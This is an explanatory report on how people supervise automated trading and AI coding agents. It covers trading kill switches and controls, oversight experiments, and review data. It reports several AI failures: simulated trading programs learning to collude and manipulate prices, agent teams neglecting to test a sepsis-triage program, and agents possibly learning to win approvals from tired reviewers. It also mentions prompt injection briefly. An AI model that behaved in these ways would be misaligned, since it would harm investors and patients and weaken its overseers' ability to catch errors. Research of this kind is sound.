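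In February 2017 a ship dragged its anchor across both transatlantic cables that linked Tyler Capital to its trading system near Chicago. The system sat beside the exchange's computers and went on trading normally, but staff in London could no longer follow its orders closely. They received an automatic alert at once. The head of trading opened the exchange's slower monitoring tool, talked to engineers and the network supplier, and decided that the tool was not good enough. He used the kill switch to take the firm out of the market. The process took almost 30 minutes.

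This was good supervision by industry standards. Min and Borch report that firms routinely stop their programs when losses become excessive, whereas Tyler Capital stopped a working program because nobody could watch it properly. In autumn 2018, Tyler Capital also hired a law firm to stage an imaginary disaster and question staff about it. Engineers had to relax some of the system's controls to make the disaster possible.

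Yet 30 minutes is two-thirds of the time in which Knight lost over $460 million. The comparison is harsh, because nothing was going wrong with Tyler Capital's trades and staff would probably have reacted faster to mounting losses. But the case gives a realistic figure for how long intervention takes when a careful firm has a working alert, a written procedure and a kill switch. Staff spent nearly all of the half hour finding out what had happened and deciding what to do.

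Stopping can also hurt other people. During the Flash Crash, the New York Stock Exchange's public price data was more than 20 seconds late for some shares, while the faster data it sold to trading firms was 0.008 seconds late on average. Many firms compared the two as a safety check. When the prices differed, their programs stopped trading, and the market lost buyers while prices were falling. The official investigation did not consider these withdrawals a main cause of the crash, though later researchers have argued that they mattered more. Min and Borch quote the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who describes the withdrawals as "individually prudent, rule-bound behavior" that may have caused collective turmoil.

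Min and Borch suggest requiring market makers to keep trading in difficult conditions. Under the London Stock Exchange's standard agreement, market makers in derivatives need to be present for only half of a normal trading day. But a stricter duty would conflict with a firm's need to switch off a program it cannot monitor. Switching it off may protect the firm but endanger the market, so somebody has to supervise the market as a whole as well as individual firms.

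### What people inside the firms do not understand

Trading firms often divide knowledge of their programs on purpose. At one firm in Beunza and colleagues' study, each researcher knew only part of the strategy, and one or two people could see all of it. This stops employees from taking the strategy to a rival, but it also means most of the people who might notice a fault cannot explain the whole system.

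One person interviewed by Beunza and colleagues thought that traders were losing the instincts they had developed on trading floors. But that person was the only one in the study who did not work in computer-based trading, and Beunza and colleagues point out that these skills may no longer be needed.

Machine-learning programs are even harder to explain, and firms have sometimes refused to use them for that reason. *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) draws on 45 interviews with people who worked with machine learning in finance. At a large British hedge fund, researchers built a model that performed better on ten years of past data than anything they had made before. Senior managers rejected it because nobody could say where its predictions came from. Others preferred simple statistical models because they could predict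 how these would behave under stress.

Other firms accept knowing less about how their systems work. Borch (2022), in *Machine Learning, Knowledge Risk, and Principal-agent Problems in Automated Trading*, found that firms using some kinds of machine learning lacked insight into how and why their systems produced trading rules. Borch and Min (2022), in *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability*, followed one firm's efforts to explain its system's predictions. The problem seems to have lasted, since the University of Copenhagen's *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026), a notice of Borch's new book, describes trading systems that are increasingly opaque even to their designers.

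Managers can also lose oversight of older programs, which follow rules written by people. ScienceNordic's *Stock markets are facing a major challenge* explains that firms often have competing teams of traders, and managers struggle to keep track of what each team is building and how the programs affect one another. Limits on how much a program may invest help, but the right limits are hard to choose for a system that nobody understands.

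Most of this fieldwork comes from one group around Christian Borch in Copenhagen, and the studies draw on overlapping interviews, so they should count as one large body of evidence rather than several independent confirmations. Firms that let sociologists in are also likely to be among the better run. Min and Borch say Tyler Capital went further than any other firm they encountered.

The FCA, which had less need to rely on invitations, found that all ten firms had adequate automatic checks on their orders. But in some firms, compliance staff knew too little about algorithms to challenge how the algorithms traded, or did not understand the controls well. Some firms that bought algorithms had limited knowledge of how their suppliers had developed them. Sometimes only a few people had to investigate a large volume of market-abuse alerts, and some simulations covered too narrow a range of conditions.

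The FCA relied mainly on firms' own assessments, supporting documents and meetings, so "adequate" does not mean that it tried to break the controls. *FCA Findings Following UK Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls*, a summary by the law firm Katten, dates the previous review of this kind to February 2018. After the new review, the FCA asked two firms for formal assurances that they would make progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). As of September 2025, it had sent no further data requests.

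### Lost or moved?

On a favourable reading, people gave up a task they could no longer do and kept control by better means. They decide which programs may trade, how much each may lose and when trading must stop. No large US broker is known to have been ruined since 2012 as Knight was. When the Citigroup trader made his typing error, automatic limits blocked more than half of the mistaken order.

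Those limits can also be read less favourably, because they replaced human review of orders. People often cannot explain the orders, and for ten years after the Flash Crash they had no complete record from which to reconstruct them. Most of the rules came only after damage had been done. The Market Access Rule is the main exception, but it failed to prevent the best-known accident of the kind it was written for.

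The share of individual orders that people review has clearly collapsed. Hansen and Borch cite a figure of about 50 billion quotes, cancellations and trades a day for the US industry's self-regulator to monitor. Checking each one for ten seconds would take some 17 million people working eight hours a day. Software examines all of them, and people look at what it flags. The risk manager of a European clearing bank, which settles and finances other firms' trades, described such a system to Hansen and Borch. A neural network screens millions of transactions a day, and if a client that normally makes one trade a second suddenly makes 10,000, the manager phones the client to ask whether something is wrong. Such a system can find faults that no human reader would, but only if the software flags them as unusual.

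Intervention still takes minutes, while serious harm can occur in seconds. Price bands and pauses narrow the gap by slowing the harm, since people have not become any faster. The most lasting loss has been in comprehension, both inside firms and among the staff who are supposed to question those firms. Some comprehension remains, as the rejected hedge-fund model shows.

By the criterion used here, people had lost supervision of part of the US stock market by 2009, because naked access let high-speed programs trade without any check by the broker. This lasted some years, until the rules of 2010 to 2013 largely supplied the missing limits. People recovered enough supervision to contain most failures at a single firm, but they have less protection when programs at many firms all behave as designed and together make a crash worse.

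### The conditions that made trading governable

Trading had several advantages when regulators set out to restore control, and AI agents often lack them.

Every trade in a listed share must go through a venue that somebody can order to stop. The United States has 13 stock exchanges and more than 40 other venues, but one set of price bands covers them all. Cryptocurrency exchanges have no such common rule, which is one reason nobody could halt the forced sales of October 2025 across the whole market. AI agents that write code, send messages and make payments act through thousands of unrelated systems. The nearest equivalent to an exchange is the AI company that runs the model, since it can cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Nobody can do this once users run a downloaded model on their own computers.

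A trading program can only send, change or cancel orders, and each order has a price and a quantity that software can check against a limit. An AI agent can act in far more ways, and no comparable number measures the harm that an email or a database change may do.

Exchanges recorded the precise time of every message long before regulators could combine the records. Agents also leave logs, but companies keep them in different formats and may not record what an agent read before it acted. Combining the trading records took ten years even though they were already standardised and numerical, so creating a common record of agents' actions could take longer.

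Trading firms have a strong financial reason to supervise themselves. Many trade with their owners' capital, and Min and Borch observe that those owners watch it closely. When a program is faulty, the firm sees a loss within seconds and bears most of it. But a company whose agent leaks customers' data or publishes insecure code may not learn of the damage until months later, and other people bear much of it.

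Access to an exchange also requires a licence or a licensed broker, so regulators know whom to inspect, and they can fine a firm or shut it out of the market. But anybody with a payment card can run an AI agent. Employers, banks and software platforms could demand checks before they let agents into their systems, as brokers do for their customers, but most have no legal duty to do so.

Finally, tests and limits work best for a program that keeps behaving as it did in testing. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, argue that firms designed their trading controls for fixed rules that someone can audit, and that AI systems that keep retraining break this assumption. An outside supplier can also change the model beneath a trading strategy without setting off any of the firm's alarms. Of 75 large US money managers that disclosed in regulatory filings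 that they use AI, 24 reported a formal policy for governing it, though others may have policies they did not mention. These are licensed firms that already have risk departments and kill switches, so businesses with no such history are likely to be further behind.

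## Controlled experiments: people supervising machines, and machines trading with each other

Trading records and interviews cannot show how often supervisors miss a fault, because they leave out faults that nobody noticed. In an experiment, researchers can plant faults and count how many people catch them. They can also run a simulated market repeatedly to see what trading programs learn from one another.

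### How often people catch an agent's mistakes

*Looks Fine to Me*, the study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, gave each participant six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one faulty solution that failed an automatic check, and one faulty solution that passed it. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

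Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. In 79 per cent of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. The difference doesn't prove that more time would have helped, since fixing a defect also takes time.

Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

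A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, though the difference remained when the researchers adjusted for difficulty. If the effect is real, reliable agents will be especially hard to supervise, because people will see few failures that remind them to check.

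Participants fixed 28 per cent of silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed. Feedback may have helped, but so may practice, and the study had no group without feedback. It also did not test time pressure, though in 12 interviews beforehand people said that they checked less when they were in a hurry, and one said that this might happen without their noticing.

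Professional reviewers who know their own software might do better than these participants. But the participants may have been more alert than people are at work, because a third of the tasks contained a silent defect and they knew researchers were watching.

### Better displays and more approvals

A clearer display can speed up checking without making it more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, using an agent that operates a web browser. With the original display, which listed every step the agent took, people and the agent together got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held only two.

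The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely changed, though a moderate gain could easily go undetected with 12 participants. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people who missed one with the old display. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process, so describing the process well can make a wrong answer more convincing.

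Asking people to approve more actions can also make oversight less effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who pays less attention after each request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent proposes 500 actions a day and 10 are dangerous. If software sends the reviewer the 50 most suspicious actions, including 8 dangerous ones, and the reviewer catches 90 per cent of those 8, the reviewer stops about 7. If it sends all 500 and the tired reviewer catches 40 per cent of the 10 dangerous ones, the reviewer stops only 4. The best number of requests depends on how quickly people tire, which the study assumes rather than measures.

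Much of the evidence for such fatigue comes from the companies that sell agents. Anthropic and Perplexity both described it as a core weakness in their replies to a US government consultation, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

The amount of review an agent needs can also be hard to predict from its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach a reliability target of 76 per cent, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's.

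Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say tired users lose practice and can also make the agent harder to supervise. If a company trains an agent on users' approvals, the agent may learn to write confident, simplified plans that people approve without much thought.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's, do some of the work without AI, and take turns at the job. Employers could plant known errors to test reviewers' attention and make sure that whoever approves the work does not benefit from approving it. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent's plan while the agent carries it out.

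Their argument relies heavily on research into older kinds of automation and on users' own accounts, and they do not test their remedies on people who oversee agents. The experiments on coding and browsing agents also did not vary whether reviewers would be held accountable for the errors they missed, so these experiments cannot show whether accountability helps.

### What programmers learn when AI writes the code

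Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether using AI stops programmers from learning the skills they need to supervise it. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half could use an AI chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

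The group with AI scored 17 per cent lower on the quiz and was not significantly faster on the tasks. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because its members ran into errors and had to fix them.

How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Those who handed it the whole job finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 per cent. Those who let it write the code and then worked to understand the result took 24 minutes and scored 86 per cent. But these groups were very small, and people chose their own approach, so the more motivated programmers may have asked more questions.

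The experiment measured what people failed to learn in a single session, so it doesn't show whether experienced programmers lose skills over years. It also used a chat assistant, which leaves the user more to do than a coding agent does. Even so, the lower quiz scores give some support to Catalini and colleagues' expectation that the supply of expert reviewers will shrink.

### Teams of agents check less

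Companies that run short of human reviewers may ask agents to check each other. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of agents is as careful as a single agent running on the same model.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95 per cent target meant treating at least 27 people, which raised the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to put one goal ahead of the other.

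In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a project-manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A company therefore cannot rely on tests of a single agent, or of a team on another task, to predict how a team will behave.

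The coding agents tended to keep to their own parts of the job. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients or try to fix it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan and colleagues estimated how much of each improvement over an ordinary team these three behaviours could explain.

| Arrangement in the sepsis task | Gain over an ordinary team, in percentage points | Gain left after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
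|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead was a coding agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. The written specification seems to have worked differently, by making each agent more cautious in its own part. Using both was the most reliable remedy. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions stressed safety. In the sepsis task, telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap either.

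The study covered only Anthropic's models, and another AI model labelled the agents' behaviour after learning how each run had turned out. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The results do not show that naming a responsible person would work equally well among human reviewers. But they suggest a weakness in reviewing agents' work piece by piece, since a reviewer could approve every part and still miss a failure that appears only when the parts run together.

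### How trading algorithms learn to hold back

Like the pricing algorithms that Tsvetkova and colleagues discuss, trading programs in simulations can learn to coordinate without communicating. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several learning programs are given an asset's value and trade on that information. The market also has traders who buy and sell at random, investors who react to the price but not to news, and a market maker who sets the price.

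In each round, a program sees the asset's current value and the previous round's value and price. It does not know who its rivals are or how the market sets prices. It chooses how much to buy or sell, then learns its profit. The program keeps a table with an estimate of how well each possible trade pays in each situation, and after every round it updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

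Here α is the weight on new experience and ρ is the weight on future profits. Suppose α is 0.1, ρ is 0.95 and the old estimate is 100. If the trade earns 8 and the best estimate for the next situation is 98, the new estimate is 90 + 0.1 × (8 + 93.1), or about 100.1. The program usually makes the trade with the highest estimate, but sometimes it tries one at random, which it does less often over time. This method is called Q-learning.

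Trading programs can earn more if they all limit how much they trade. Suppose an asset is worth $10, its price starts at $8, and each unit that someone buys raises the price by one cent for everyone. If two traders buy 50 units each, the price reaches $9 and each earns $50. But if one buys 75 while the other still buys 50, the first earns $56.25 and the second only $37.50. When both pursue their own immediate profit, they buy about 67 units each and earn about $44. Two people would normally need an agreement to stay at 50. The simulated programs learned to limit their trading without one, in two ways.

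When there is little random trading, the programs do it through price triggers. Early on, large trades pay well because rivals are still trading at random. Once all the programs trade heavily, prices move sharply and profits fall. Through occasional trials, the programs then learn that small trades pay better after a round in which the price moved only moderately. Making small trades after such rounds keeps price movements moderate, so the programs continue to trade lightly. After a sharp movement, heavy trading still has the highest estimated payoff, so they all go back to it for a while. A program that trades too heavily therefore sets off a period of low profits for everyone, which works like a punishment.

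When there is a lot of random trading, the programs avoid large trades because they learn badly. If random traders happen to buy at the same time as a program, they push up the price, and a large purchase can lose a lot of money. The program then lowers its estimate of how profitable large purchases are and rarely tries them again, so the estimate stays too low. A lucky profit distorts the estimates for less time, because the program repeats the trade and soon corrects the error. Dou and colleagues call this discarding of good strategies over-pruning, or "artificial stupidity". The programs all profit from making this same mistake.

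In both cases other investors lose out, because the market becomes less liquid and prices reflect the asset's value less accurately. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein adds that the programs held back when there was little or a lot of random trading, but not when there was a moderate amount.

Goldstein also describes later work with Dou and Ji on programs that can plan ahead. When an asset's value rose, these programs bought until the price overshot, then gradually sold at the expense of traders who follow price trends. The programs again coordinated without communicating. Such trading could make prices unstable as well as uncompetitive.

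### Why looking for intent fails

Authorities that investigate collusion usually look for messages between firms or other evidence of a shared plan, because people find it hard to coordinate without them. In a case like these simulations, they would find no messages and no instruction to cooperate. Staff at each firm could read every order and see only a cautious program that made money, and nobody would understand what the programs were doing together.

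Supervisors could test the programs' behaviour instead. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes experiments in which researchers force one pricing program to cut its price and see whether its rivals retaliate. If a regulator could run trading firms' programs together, a similar test might reveal price triggers, though not over-pruning, which involves no retaliation.

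In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), the financial writer Aaron Brown argues that none of this is collusion, because collusion means a secret agreement and the researchers themselves deny there was one. His objection to the word is reasonable, especially for programs that merely learn badly, but other investors lose money whatever we call it. Still, a rule against the outcome would be hard to enforce. Dou and colleagues could calculate how competitive traders would have behaved in their simulated market, but a regulator would have to estimate it.

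### People and programs in the same market

Experiments in laboratory markets suggest that programs can beat people at trading even without much advantage in speed. *Time Matters* (Hanifan, Watson and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments based on a design by the economist Vernon Smith. The researchers privately tell each buyer the most they may pay and each seller the least they may accept, and each tries to get the best price within those limits. In 2001, researchers using IBM's systems put people and programs into such a market and slowed the programs to roughly human reaction times, so that some acted about once a second and others about once every five seconds. The programs still earned more than the people.

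This suggests that slowing programs down could give supervisors more time without removing a firm's reason to use them. In another experiment, programs much faster than people traded mostly with each other, so human traders may see little of what the fastest programs do.

These markets test how well traders bargain, but leave out the research and contacts that may give a person better information. *The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model of that advantage. In the model, people receive private but imperfect information about an asset, while AI traders learn only from its price. The most skilled people always earn more than the AI traders, because they combine their private information with the price, which is a less accurate guide on its own. Even people who ignore what prices reveal usually earn more than the AI traders, and earn less only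 when there is little random trading and their private information is neither very good nor very poor.

The result depends heavily on the AI traders not having good private information. An AI system that could interpret company reports as well as a human analyst might not have this disadvantage. The model also compares profits, but a person who can earn more than a program may still be unable to stop it in time.

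### Do the simulations carry over to real markets?

People may behave differently in a laboratory than they do at work. Goldstein argues that this is unlikely to be a problem with AI agents, because they "do not know the difference between the two". He considers the simulations quite credible as evidence about real markets. In slides on the same work, Goldstein (2026) says more mildly that AI experiments are "less subject to external validity concerns" than human ones.

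This answers only one of the doubts. Even if a program behaves the same way everywhere, the simulation still has to use the programs that firms use and resemble the real market. Goldstein acknowledges that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. Dou and colleagues describe Q-learning as widely adopted, but *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds no evidence that it is widely used to set prices. That paper also cites work in which Q-learning programs stopped colluding when they made enough random trials.

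Small changes to a simulation can reverse its results. Hanifan and colleagues found that when they accounted for the time each program needed to calculate its orders, a simple rule that slightly improved on the best available price beat a more complex program that earlier studies had ranked first. Results also vary across Goldstein's own work. Programs that only react to past results limit their trading, programs that plan ahead manipulate prices, and the Q-learning traders in *The Limits of AI Trading*, each too small to move the price, compete until their profits shrink.

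Q-learning is also slow, and real markets may change before the programs have learned to cooperate. However, trading programs can interact millions of times very quickly, as Han (2022) points out in *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers*. Outside the laboratory, petrol stations' margins in Germany rose over a couple of years after the stations widely adopted pricing algorithms, according to research cited in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026). That makes it more plausible that algorithms can learn to keep real prices high, but petrol stations are very different from a stock exchange. Goldstein's claim is therefore too strong. The simulations show that programs can coordinate without intent, but not how often they do so in real markets or how much it costs investors.

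A different concern with trading agents built on large language models is that many of them may react to the same news in the same way. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) simulated a market with hundreds of these agents. False news could make them sell together and crash the market without triggering the kind of trading pause that US exchanges use for individual shares. Automatic halts and loss limits, set in advance and operating outside the language model, prevented the crash. They also worked in all 15 settings in which Wang and Saxena repeated the test.

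## Usage data: software engineering and AI research

Programmers adopted AI agents earlier and more widely than any other profession, so software development offers the best record of how people supervise them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that other firms had built on Anthropic's models. Software engineering accounted for almost half of these actions, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by mid-2026 Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was producing 4.5 per cent of public commits (saved changes) on GitHub, the main code-sharing site.

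### From request to release

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to fix a bug that charges some customers twice. The agent reads the code, edits several files, runs tests and opens a pull request. More automated tests then run, and a second AI system may comment on the change. A colleague may review it before somebody merges it into the main code. The shop then releases the new version, perhaps to a few customers first.

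| Stage | Where a person may look | Who has a record of it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The developer writes the task and may approve a plan | The AI company |
| Agent at work | The developer approves each action, or lets the agent run and interrupts it | The AI company |
| Finished change | The developer reads the edited lines or tries out the program | Often nobody |
| Pull request | A colleague comments, asks for changes or approves | GitHub, in public if the project is public |
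| Release | Staff watch for errors and can restore the old version | The shop |

Anthropic's figures cover the first two stages, and studies of code review use public records from the fourth. If a developer reads every line at the third stage, that reading may not appear in either source.

A pull request can wait for review without harm, but that review can't prevent damage the agent does while it works if it has access to the shop's live database.

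### Longer runs and fewer approvals

Anthropic measured the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of turns last less than about 45 seconds, and that figure barely changed over several months. The longest turns became longer. The longest 0.1% lasted at least about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes in early January 2026. A developer who gives the agent 50 instructions a day would see a turn that long about once a month.

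The figure then fell to about 42 minutes. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and because people went back from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. The earlier rise was smooth, even when new models came out, so users' growing trust and ambition probably contributed to it along with better models. Running time is an imperfect measure of independence, because a faster model can do the same unsupervised work in fewer minutes.

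Claude Code asks for permission before each action unless the user changes the settings. People who had used it fewer than 50 times turned on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions.

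These numbers could mean that people supervise less as they grow comfortable, like the Understanding AI author who gave blanket approval to requests without understanding them. Anthropic interprets them as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong. In the terms used earlier, users move from being in the loop to being on the loop.

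The interruptions only weakly support Anthropic's reading. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32 per cent. In another 17 per cent they interrupted because Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much, and in 7 per cent because they already had enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they correct the agent in about 3 per cent of turns. Nobody knows how many of the uninterrupted turns they were watching. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, so the comparison may partly reflect who stays.

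Claude Code also stops to ask for clarification, and does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This can save a supervisor a good deal of monitoring, but an agent is unlikely to ask when it is confident in a wrong answer.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in its broader sample, which covers agents built by other firms. About 73 per cent of actions seemed to have a person in the loop in some way, and 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000 actions, seemed irreversible. People were involved in 67 per cent of actions for complex goals, compared with 87 per cent for minimal ones. Claude made these classifications, and manual checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true level is probably lower. However, some customers may review the results later, which Anthropic cannot observe.

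Use has grown since that study. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and reported that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Sessions without human approvals may still be checked, because Claude Code now has an "auto mode" in which software checks the agent's actions in place of the user. The programmer Simon Willison considers this better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that the mode would still have failed to prevent the unwanted action in 11 per cent of cases. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

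Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude probably needed less correcting, but interventions would also fall if staff stopped noticing mistakes, so the number of interventions is a poor measure of supervision unless someone also counts the mistakes they missed.

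### The conflict over code review

Studies of pull requests disagree about whether human review of agents' work is increasing or declining. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the full histories of public GitHub projects that used coding agents. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14 per cent, the steady rate for human-written pull requests.

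Other results point the opposite way. One analysis found no record of human review for 61.4 per cent of agents' pull requests. Yu and colleagues, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, followed individual reviewers and found that they approved more and commented less over time.

Much of the disagreement comes from how studies classify the developer who asked the agent for the change. Agarwal and colleagues found that this choice can reverse the comparison between agents and people. They report that this developer was the only person to examine 40.1 per cent of agents' pull requests, while the equivalent group made up 21.5 per cent of human pull requests.

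| Who examined the change | 100 merged pull requests by agents | 100 merged pull requests by people |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague | 46 | 65 |
| Only the developer who requested or wrote it | 40 | 21 |
| Nobody | 14 | 14 |

If the developer who requested the agent's change counts as an independent reviewer, 86 of the agents' pull requests had independent review, compared with 65 of the human ones. If that developer counts as an author checking their own work, the agents' figure drops to 46, below the human figure. Suppose also that in 8 of those 46, the colleague merged the change without filing a formal review. In a study that counted only formal reviews by colleagues, 62 of the 100 would then have no review. The share of the same pull requests without review can therefore be 14 per cent or 62 per cent, depending on how review is defined.

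Neither classification is obviously right. The developer did not write the code, so reading it is a second check. But a developer who described the task badly may well miss that the agent solved the wrong problem, and also wants the job finished. The developer's reading counts toward review coverage as defined here, although a colleague is better at catching misunderstandings.

The results also depend on the sample. Some studies count only merged pull requests, while others include those that somebody closed without reading. A figure from mid-2025 describes a different group of users from one for 2026. Totals across all pull requests give the busiest projects the most weight, while figures for the typical project give a small hobby project as much weight as a large company's.

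The finding that reviewers grow laxer is compatible with a rise in the share of changes reviewed. If careful companies start using agents and require a review of every change, that share rises. But each reviewer, facing more changes that mostly turn out fine, may look less closely at each one. Agarwal and colleagues report that agents' pull requests attract less discussion per line than people's and that developers merge them several times faster. Careless reviewing could explain this pattern, but easy changes would also produce it.

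Because the records were inconclusive, Agarwal and colleagues examined what programmers say. They used a language model to label a sample of 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads, then built a theory from the results by hand. Its main claim is that the expertise of a team's reviewers and the way the team organises review determine whether code gets better or worse, rather than AI itself. That agrees with the view that institutions can keep pace, but it is a hypothesis drawn from opinions. Vendors and enthusiastic early users write a large share of such material, and AI may have written some of it.

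Review of agents' code has probably not collapsed in public projects, as someone seems to at least glance at most merged changes. The evidence on the quality of these reviews is less encouraging.

### Review in AI projects

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined the share of changes reviewed and the attention each change received. They studied public projects run by 224 organisations that develop AI, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. They compared October 2025 to June 2026 with the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common. A change counted as reviewed if a person other than its author filed a formal review.

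By this measure, people reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no detectable use of AI, the same as in 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use. But this gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues gave each contributor equal weight, which suggests it came from a minority of prolific contributors.

The rate was much lower for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, or nearly five every working day. At the lowest point, people reviewed fewer than 30 per cent of these accounts' changes. In projects that were active throughout the study, the typical figure was 40 per cent. Bodkin and colleagues call the owners of these accounts "fleet operators", but chose them by volume alone, so some may not have used AI agents. They had also received less review in 2024, when the rate was about 50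 per cent. The result fits the earlier arithmetic of review coverage, which applies whether people or AI agents write the changes.

By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 36 per cent of its early 2024 level for pull requests that used AI, and to 46 per cent for the others. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor's code output rose to 2.83 times its former level. Multiplying 2.83 by 0.46 gives 1.3, so reviewers may be writing slightly more comments in total than before. This estimate is rough because the two figures describe different groups of pull requests, but it suggests that reviewers are paying about as much attention as before, spread over far more code.

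Comments per line can fall without review getting worse. Agents write long tests and routine code that may call for little discussion, and automated tools now catch many small faults that people used to point out. Bodkin and colleagues therefore treat the decline only as a sign that reviewers may be paying less attention.

### Supervision inside the AI laboratories

The leading AI companies do most of their work in private, and they have automated more of it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems as of May 2026, and the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code a day as in 2024, according to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*.

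The share of code written by AI, like the share of trading done by algorithms, is weak evidence of how much people supervise the work. The Next Web reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produces more code. This is mildly reassuring, since changes would not queue for reviewers if the company had stopped requiring review. But a queue also gives managers a reason to reduce review. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, places Anthropic at a stage of AI adoption in which people step in only by exception. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

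Writing code is also only part of AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing model training, from research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring AI's share of all of this work. By this measure, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The measure weights tasks by the time a person would need for them, and Claude provides some of the ratings.

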